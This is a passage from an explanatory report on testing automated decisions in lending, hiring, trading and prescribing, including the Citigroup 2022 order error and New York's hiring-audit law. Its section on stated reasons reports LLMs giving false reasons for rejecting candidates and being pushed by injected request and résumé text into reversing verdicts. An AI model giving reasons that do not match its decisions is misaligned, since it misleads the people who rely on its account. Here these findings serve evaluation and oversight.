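3. It sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. For an error target α, the cut-off is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 5% target that is 1,000 × 0.95, the 950th smallest score.
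4. For a new applicant, it works out the score that each possible outcome would have, and keeps every outcome at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 950th smallest score is 0.88. For the applicant with an 84% chance of repaying, "repays" scores 0.16 and "defaults" scores 0.84. Both scores are below 0.88, so both outcomes stay in the set and the check abstains. For an applicant with a 95% chance, "defaults" scores 0.95, which is above 0.88, so only "repays" stays in the set.

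The method assumes that the new applicant is exchangeable with the 999 earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases was equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new applicant's true score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 950 in 1,000 chance of falling at or below the cut-off, and whenever it does, the set contains the true outcome. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets with both outcomes, and so more abstentions.

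The check would be nearly useless for testing this lender's refusals. The lender refuses everyone with a repayment chance below 87%, and the set contains both outcomes for anyone between 12% and 88%, so the check would hold almost every refusal. This happens because lenders refuse many people who would probably repay. A more useful test would measure how much the estimate might change, for example by retraining the model on different samples of past loans, and hold the case if the range of estimates crosses 87%.

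*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) applied similar reasoning to hiring. The researchers simulated pools of 1,000 candidates from which a recruiter would see 50. When they accounted for uncertainty in the scores, most candidates' possible ranks overlapped, so the exact order meant little.

### Why the guarantee holds only on average

The 95% is an average over all applicants. If recent immigrants make up 5% of them, the sets could be wrong for every immigrant and right for everyone else, and the lender would still meet its target.

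*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measures this effect for rare outcomes. It tests seven types of model on 15 public datasets, including one of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, of whom 22.1% defaulted. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 57.7% of the defaulters. The overall figure can still reach 90% if the sets contain the true outcome for about 99% of the customers who paid.

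Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome raised the figure for defaulters to 90.3%. But it also increased the share of cases that went to review from 12.5% to 38.3% across all 15 datasets, several of which did not involve decisions about people.

A lender could also calculate a separate cut-off for each group of applicants. With a 5% error target, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. No such collection of past outcomes exists for one particular person, so no method of this kind can guarantee that person a 95% chance of a correct set.

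The guarantee also no longer holds when the population changes, because new applicants are not exchangeable with the old ones. If the share of defaulters in the Taiwanese data doubled and nothing else changed, the overall figure would fall from 90% to about 81%. Using separate cut-offs for each outcome would preserve the guarantee in that case, but not if future defaulters began to look like reliable customers.

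In lending, the assumption is doubtful from the start. The calibration cases are all approved loans because of the selective labels mentioned earlier, but new applicants include the kind of people the lender used to refuse.

Singh and colleagues treat an empty set, in which neither outcome is below its cut-off, as a sign of an unusual applicant. But with only two outcomes, a set is empty only if the model's estimate falls between the two cut-offs, so an applicant unlike anyone in the training data would normally pass the check if the model gave them a 99% score.

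### Abstention in hiring

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs abstain when they should. The researchers generated pairs of résumés from 186 real job advertisements. In some pairs, one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. In others, the candidates were equally qualified and differed only in details such as names that suggest race or gender. Nine LLMs had to choose the better candidate or abstain. The table shows results for five of them. The ranges cover résumés written by two AI systems, and the last column covers only software engineering jobs.

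| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Abstained when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

When the models failed on unequal pairs, they usually abstained instead of choosing the weaker candidate (93% of such errors for the median model). Abstaining is the less harmful error if a person then reads both résumés. But a high abstention rate is not enough. Llama 3.3 70B recognised nearly all the equal pairs but also abstained on many where one candidate was plainly better. On real résumés from an online forum, the nine models chose correctly about 9 percentage points less often on average.

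Newer models have replaced most of these, but Roy and colleagues found a different weakness in more recent ones. All four LLMs they tested chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second. Two of them chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. An employer could run each comparison twice, in opposite orders, and hold the case if the winner changes. This would catch choices that depend on order, but not a model that picks the weaker candidate both times.

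### Whether the stated reason matches the score

A refusal letter often has to give reasons, and a check can test them before the letter is sent. The check takes the stated reasons, the applicant's data and the model, and flags any reason that did not drive the score.

A common tool for credit models is the Shapley value, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved "reference" applicant's score among the factors. The software starts with the reference applicant's data, switches one factor at a time to the real applicant's value, and records each change in the score. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order. With six groups of factors, this takes 64 runs of the model per reference applicant, according to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which is practical before a letter is sent. However, the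 result depends on the choice of reference, and a large value for a group such as card debt does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

The largest values may not be the most useful reasons either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 points only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

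| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the bureau had reported credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to look at that figure, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor. The letter would still pass a check that recalculated the same Shapley values.

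A check can also change the facts that the letter names, rerun the decision and test whether the outcome changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used this method on 141,750 explanations that 20 LLMs wrote for refusals under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which ruled them out. The LLM's explanation correctly named the assets but left out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again.

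A check can test whether acting on an explanation could help, but only if the software can run the decision rules again. That is possible for a lender but not for a recruiter working from impressions. When a request failed for several reasons, whether the stated reason was correct predicted the test result no better than chance. The strongest models' explanations passed in 92% to 99% of these cases.

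If an LLM makes the decision, its account of its own reasons needs separate testing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among entries in encyclopedia questions and say what the rejected entry lacked. In about 32% of specific rejections, the entry did contain the supposedly missing fact. A check could catch that error by searching the text. When the fact was missing, adding it changed one group of models' choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In a second group, the difference was not clear.

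Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that LLMs' explanations help to predict their behaviour, though some are highly misleading. Roy and colleagues also tested requests and résumé text that pushed the models towards a different verdict. New inconsistencies appeared in the justifications for all 93 decisions that reversed, and for 8 of the 2,098 that did not reverse. Comparing the reasons with the résumé could therefore help to reveal tampering.

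### Sound by every test and still wrong

Suppose the credit bureau has added a stranger's default to an applicant's file, and the lender refuses the loan because of it. The refusal is wrong, but it passes every test. The data are complete and plausible, the applicant meets the age rule, and the loan is an ordinary size. The file resembles thousands in the training data, and every retrained version of the model estimates the chance of repayment at well below 87%. The letter correctly gives the default as the reason for the refusal.

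All of these tests compare a decision with something the organisation already has, such as its data, rules or model, so they cannot detect an error that those sources all share. The standard itself may also be wrong. If the lender's profit and loss figures are out of date, so is the 87% minimum, and a refusal that applies it correctly may still be a mistake.

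## Hard blocks, warnings and false alarms

Most of these tests need a limit, such as how far two income figures may differ before the check holds the case. The organisation must also decide what happens when a case exceeds the limit, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

### Choosing the limit

Suppose a proposed decision has probability q of being faulty. Let D be the cost of delaying a sound decision and L the loss from letting a faulty one through. Stopping the decision costs D if it was sound, so the average cost of stopping is (1 − q)D. Letting it through costs qL on average. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − q)D < qL, which rearranges to

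q > D / (D + L).

With D at $20 and L at $980, the threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. The lender should therefore hold a decision that is 97% likely to be sound, because one fault costs as much as 49 delays.

The formula applies when reviews are free and always find the fault. If each held case costs $10 in staff time, the threshold rises to 30/1,000, or 3%. If reviews are free but reviewers find only half the faults, stopping a faulty decision saves $490 on average, and the threshold is 20/510, or about 4%.

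Few checks produce a probability. An income check produces a difference between two figures, so the lender has to find out how often a difference of a given size means a fault. Suppose staff examine a sample of old cases and find faults in 0.5% of those where the incomes differed by 10% to 20%, 1.5% where they differed by 20% to 30%, and 4% where they differed by 30% to 40%. The lender should set the limit at 30%, because the share of faults passes 2% there. The sample has to include cases that the existing check let through, or the lender will never learn about faults below its current limit.

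For faults too rare for this method, the lender can set a limit above anything it would legitimately do. If its largest loan is $50,000, a payout of $500,000 is almost certainly a mistake, and a hard block at $100,000 would cause almost no false alarms. A soft block, which only warns, suits cases where the person proposing the action may know something the software does not. When software sends refusals on its own, a warning does nothing unless it brings the case to a person.

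### Whose costs count

A lender that counts only its own losses will check approvals more strictly than refusals. In the earlier example, a borrower who defaulted cost the lender $5,200, while refusing someone who would have repaid cost it $800. With D at $20, the lender would hold an approval if the chance of a fault was above 0.4%, but a refusal only if that chance was above 2.4%.

Including the applicant's losses changes the second figure. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, they may borrow elsewhere and pay, say, $1,500 more in interest. Adding this to the lender's $800 makes L $2,300 and lowers the threshold for holding a refusal to 0.9%. But delays can also cost applicants money. An applicant who is rightly refused but hears two days late might spend $60 on a hire car before applying elsewhere. This makes D $80 and raises the threshold to 3.4%.

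A lender that ignores applicants' losses can therefore check too little or too much, depending on the amounts. Even a total that includes those losses treats a dollar lost by a bank as equal to a dollar lost by someone with no savings, which is hard to defend.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 1% of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions are faulty, and a check catches 90% of the faulty ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones.

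| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The check looks accurate when tested on faulty and sound decisions separately, but sound decisions outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the sound decisions produces most of the flags.

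The check is still worth running because its 495 false alarms cost $9,900 at $20 each, while catching 90 faults saves $88,200. It is also better than the looser check described earlier, which caught 80 faults and raised 198 false alarms. Of the 307 extra flags, ten (3.3%) are faults, which is above the 2% threshold. Tightening the limit further would save money only while more than 2% of the additional flags were faults, regardless of the average for all flags.

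The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common faults are. If b is the share of decisions that are faulty, c the share of faults caught and f the share of sound decisions flagged, it equals

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If the lender fixed its data supply and faults fell to 0.1% of decisions, the same check would catch nine faults and raise about 500 false alarms a day. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be right, and the check would cost more than it saved. An organisation that improves its system therefore has to reset its checks.

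Frequent false alarms are also a problem for soft blocks. If 85% of warnings are false alarms, people who receive them learn that overriding is usually correct.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade, but the order system created a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reconstructed the events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

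A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. One field took the value in dollars and another took the number of units of a share index, each worth about $7,700. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, then checked the size in a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind that field was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

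At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's investigation, 65 of these reported hard blocks and the rest reported soft ones. The pop-up showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list meant going through 40 screens. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A second box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

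| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks and the trading system's rejections together stopped about $255 billion before any selling began. The seven rejections were partly luck, since they resulted from missing data and holiday market closures. The trading program spread its sales over the day, so most of the remaining $189 billion did not reach the exchanges at once. Four further controls suspended orders as they ran.

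At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report and saw a large and growing negative position that should have been positive. By the time the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

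### What the blocks stopped and the warnings did not

The hard blocks in the order system stopped 56% of the basket's value without relying on anyone to read a message. The rest passed the blocks because the limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares, applied to each order separately. The dollar limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which would have been about $166,000.

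Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The London basket was 111 times that size, and the FCA concluded that the New York block would have cancelled every order in it. A limit on each order's size relative to the stock's average daily trading would have done the same. The firm had such a hard block, set at 95%, for orders sent straight to the exchanges, but had not applied it to orders sent through the trading program.

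A $4 billion limit is crude. It would not have stopped the trader from ordering $580 million by typing one zero too many. The desk relied on a soft block at $100 million to catch errors of that size, which was a sensible level because it would not have flagged the intended $58 million basket. The soft block did go off on 2 May, but because price data was missing, the message showed only that the software could not find a value, and it was at the bottom of the list. A basket whose value the software can't calculate is a good candidate for a hard block, because the check has in effect broken down.

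The long list explains only part of the failure. The second box showed one correct figure, some 3,400 times the intended value, and the trader accepted that too, perhaps out of habit. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by a law firm, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, since one click cleared them all. An incident on the same desk in November 2020 supports this. A software change had wrongly added price limits to a basket, and a pop-up warned of them. The trader closed it and sent the orders, a mistake that cost the firm little, and later explained that traders often received that pop-up because of problems with market data.

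Staff monitoring alerts did no better. On 2 May the team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 messages about suspended orders, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The order of alerts can also matter. In May 2018 the firm was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring screen did not link the two rejections or rank alerts by size, and staff saw only the rejected purchase in time. They bought 2 million shares without making the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

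### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospitals have much better data on how people respond to warnings. Prescribing software checks each drug order against the patient's record and warns of allergies, unsuitable doses and drug interactions. In most systems, the clinician can override the warning.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the available studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million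 alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of them. Every 100 inpatient drug orders there produced 323 alerts.

People often attribute such figures to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and so miss the important ones.

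But a high override rate does not prove fatigue. If 85% of a check's flags are false alarms, a reviewer with perfect judgement will override 85% of them. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians checked clinicians' overrides against patients' records and medical guidelines. Across studies, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Common reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that the clinician would monitor the patient.

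The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by alert type. In one of the studies, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. A manager who looked only at override rates would have wrongly worried more about the allergy alerts.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue. They argue that clinicians who ignored alerts out of fatigue would override every type at similar rates. Where the rates differ, clinicians may be underestimating one kind of risk, and making the alert's severity clearer could help more than removing alerts. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from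 an established baseline. A lender could measure fatigue with its own warnings this way, but only if it began judging a sample of overrides as soon as it introduced the check.

### Fewer alerts, better alerts and harder stops

If false alarms cause people to ignore warnings, removing the least useful warnings should help. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* tested this at a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing intermediate-severity alerts in January 2014. The 2019 study compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

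| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug orders that produced an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| All alerts: accepted | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts: accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Allergy alerts: accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate drug alerts: accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The last three rows cover only orders that produced a single alert. Clinicians still overrode more than nine alerts in ten, and they did not pay more attention to the alerts that the hospital had not changed. Even the rise for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the earlier figure mixed intermediate and severe alerts, and clinicians may have accepted the severe ones just as often before. The hospital also kept the existing design, which showed several kinds of alert in one window, in the same font and colour, with a single button to override them.

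Choosing alerts for a particular setting has produced a better result. A randomised trial introduced alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units only for drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. The units adopted the new alerts in random order over a year. Staff then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* quotes Ameen Abu-Hanna, a professor at the university hospital that led the trial, as recommending "fewer and more relevant alerts". Five of the units had previously used general interaction alerts and the other four had used none, so the 12% does not measure the effect of reducing alerts alone.

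Hospitals have also tried making alerts harder to override. Researchers in Philadelphia tested a "nearly hard stop" alert meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding. They randomly assigned clinicians to the new alert or to usual practice. Penn Medicine, the university health system involved, reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the new alert, compared with 13.5% in the usual-practice group.

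The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed. None of them came to harm. Clinicians gave up 111 orders after 194 hard-stop alerts, compared with about 26 if they had done so at the other group's rate. The stricter alert therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders but delayed four needed treatments. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 would have led to serious bleeding, which the trial did not establish. A single average for D is also a poor guide, because most delays may do very little harm, while a delay for a patient with a dangerous clot could be fatal. A hard block therefore needs a fast way for somebody else to release it.

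The wider evidence on alerts is favourable, but less so in randomised trials. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 50 of 56 before-and-after studies reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomised trials. Only three of those trials reported patient outcomes.

### How limits decay

A suitable limit can become wrong when conditions change. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% since the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings, staff raised the limit to 15%, which was reasonable at the time because a 5% move no longer suggested a fault. But nobody reviewed the limit when markets calmed down, and it was still 15% on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount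 sold.

People can also loosen limits meant to restrain them. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size of automated price quotes without the required approval from a risk committee, and 31 of these changes raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval, and the software let them make the changes without it.

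Checks are sometimes disabled by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug caused this to disable three others, including the one that detected repeated orders. In May the system began sending orders for a single share at about 600 a second. Because the disabled check raised no alerts, the exchange noticed the problem first. Staff stopped the system after it had generated 1,066,493 orders.

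Each kind of decay has a fairly simple remedy. A temporary change can carry an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless somebody justifies the new one. The software can require someone outside the team that the limit restricts to approve any change. A lender can run deliberately faulty cases through the live check every week to confirm that it still works. Each test case has to go through every system that a real case would, which did not happen in Citigroup's tests.

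Reviewers can also use records of overrides to find limits that need attention. If loan officers override one warning 98% of the time, either the limit is too tight or the officers have stopped reading the warning. A reviewer can find out which by checking whether a sample of the overrides was justified. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate, including in the order system later used to create the $444 billion basket.

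Soon after that incident, on 5 May, the firm cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. It restored the 5% price limit the next day. On 13 May it added a hard block on the value of a whole basket at the London desk, nine years after the New York desk had introduced its own.

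## Discrimination, price coordination and drift across many decisions

Some harms appear only when someone counts many decisions together, so even a check with well-chosen limits misses them.

### A gap that no single rejection shows

Suppose an employer's software rejects anyone whose résumé has a gap of more than six months, then selects one in three of the remaining applicants for interview. Of 1,000 men who apply, 100 have such a gap. Of 1,000 women, 280 do, many because they left work to care for children. The software therefore selects 300 men (30%) and 240 women (24%). Every rejection follows the employer's rules, uses correct data and gives a true reason, so tests of individual decisions would not detect the difference.

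The usual measure of such a gap is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact". This employer's ratio is exactly at the limit, and one more rejected woman would put it below. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law on workplace discrimination. It plans to withdraw the guidelines containing the rule, though the statute behind them stays in force, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

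The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under its text, smaller differences may also count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of about 0.95, yet it refuses the second group twice as often. A criterion that produces a low ratio may still be fair if the job requires it, and an employer with a high ratio may still have chosen the wrong people from each group.

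### How long it takes to detect a gap

In small samples, the ratio between two groups' selection rates varies widely by chance. If 50 men and 50 women apply each week and the software selects both at a true rate of 30%, one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's in more than 40% of weeks.

A statistical test asks whether a gap is larger than chance would normally produce. At the 5% level, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. Its power is the probability that it detects a gap that does exist. For 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is about

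n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates, 1.960 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. With rates of 30% and 24%, n is 856. An employer with 50 applicants per group a week would wait about 17 weeks. In that time the software would select about 51 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, and the test would still miss the gap one time in five.

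The same gap takes longer to detect when one group is smaller. If an employer receives 95 applications a week from one ethnic group and five from another, detecting it takes about 84 weeks, because the smaller group's few applications limit the precision of the comparison, however many the larger group sends.

### Testing every day

Rerunning the test every day and stopping as soon as it finds something makes a false alarm more likely, because each run could produce one. If the true rates are equal and the employer tests all the data so far once a week for 17 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to more than 20%. If it tests every working day, the chance is more than a third, and an employer that never stopped testing would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. Comparing several ethnic groups also makes false alarms more likely.

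One correction is to set the number of tests in advance and use a stricter significance level for each. For 17 weekly tests, a level of roughly 0.8% per test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%.

Another method, a sequential test, lets the employer check the results as often as it likes. The employer pairs each man with a woman who applied at about the same time, and keeps only the pairs in which the software selected one and rejected the other. If the true selection rates are equal, the man is the one selected in half of these pairs. If the rates are 30% for men and 24% for women, he is selected in about 58%. The employer keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.15 for each pair in which the man was selected and by 0.85 for each pair in which the woman was.

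If the rates are equal, the score works like a fair bet, since the average of 1.15 and 0.85 is 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, so the employer can raise an alarm when the score reaches 40. A second score with the multipliers swapped detects a gap in the other direction. The chance that either score ever gives a false alarm is at most 5%.

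With true selection rates of 30% and 24%, the alarm comes after 16 to 17 weeks on average, though in about a third of cases it takes longer than 17. The advantage is greater when the gap is large. If the software selected 30% of men and 15% of women, the alarm would come after about four weeks, and the employer would not need to guess the size of the gap beforehand. The method assumes that the pairs are independent and that both people in a pair applied for comparable jobs.

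### Responding to a gap

To calculate any of these figures, the employer needs to know each applicant's sex, race or other traits protected by discrimination law. Many applicants don't disclose these traits, and organisations may avoid collecting them because of privacy law, although EU law makes a limited exception for detecting bias. Storing the data separately from the scoring software, and letting only those who monitor the totals see it, reduces the risk of misuse.

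Guessing traits from names and addresses is a poor substitute for knowing them. If the guesses are wrong for one person in ten, selection rates of 30% and 24% look like 29.4% and 24.6%, and the employer needs about 1,340 people per group instead of 856 to detect the difference.

In the United States, official pressure to collect such data is weakening. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. According to National Law Review, it also plans to drop a requirement to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analysed by group.

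The simplest way to correct the gap would be to interview 60 of the rejected women, but choosing them because of their sex may itself be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, faced a similar problem when white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a claim that the exam was discriminatory, or discard them and deny promotion to people who had earned it. It discarded them, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for using the exam.

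Pausing the software affects every applicant alike, so staff don't have to choose between individuals. It also keeps the software from rejecting more women while staff look for the cause of the gap between men's and women's rejection rates. But the people who replace the software may produce a gap of their own, and a pause does not help women the software has already rejected.

Retraining can help when the gap comes from the model. Developers can build several versions, compare their accuracy and selection rates on past data, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict equally well. In this example, however, the model selects the same share of men and women. The gap comes entirely from the rule about résumés, so retraining the model would not remove it.

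The employer could change the criterion for everyone. If it dropped the rule and still selected 540 of the 2,000 applicants, it would select about 270 men and 270 women, assuming the applicants with gaps were as strong as the others. The employer would need evidence for that assumption. If the rule does predict who performs well, dropping it would mean selecting some weaker applicants, and a narrower rule, such as one that ignores gaps for childcare, might keep most of the benefit.

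*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, disputes this reply. It argues that a neutral change is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The opinion is the executive branch's view, not a court ruling. On that view, an employer that dropped the rule because it failed to predict performance would be in a stronger position than one that dropped it to improve a ratio. The opinion also gives employers a reason not to monitor at all, because a record that a ratio prompted the change could become evidence of motive.

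### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required a form of group-level monitoring since July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor calculate selection-rate ratios by race and sex every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratios show a large disparity.

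In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices from only 13. The study could not determine how many of the rest broke the law, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. If two employers used the same program, the law could cover one but not the other if the second gave the program's score less weight. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

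Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and points out that a published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case worth much more. The available audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 from 31 organisations. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.80. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone.

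The published ratios are hard to rely on for several reasons, the most common being missing data: 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question. Suppose the employer in the earlier example had another 300 applicants of unknown sex. If all were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 240/1,300, or 18.5%, and the ratio 0.62. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.38. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as those whose group was known.

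Some audits used data that had little to do with the employer's decisions. The law allows several employers to pool their records, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or no records of its own applicants. It also allows test data when there are too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator.

For software that scores candidates, the legal test uses the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of that group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 400 applications, as in the earlier hiring example, the ratio is about 0.66.

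The city's enforcement was weak too. It relied on complaints, which candidates could hardly make without knowing whether the law covered the software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the responsible city department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one problem in the audits that 32 companies published, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

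None of this evidence shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Annual audits are also slow to detect problems, because a gap that begins just after one audit can go unnoticed for a year. An employer that wants to act sooner has to test its own decisions, for its own jobs and at the cut-off it uses.

### Prices that rise together

Unlike such an employer, a seller lacks the records it needs to find out whether its pricing software is coordinating with a competitor's, because the harm depends on how both programs behave. Two sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each program cuts its price whenever the other does, because neither seller then gains much by cutting first.

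The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between their prices and costs. No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. A station might also adopt software because its local market was already changing. To separate this from the software's effect, the researchers relied on whether the brand's headquarters had adopted it, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

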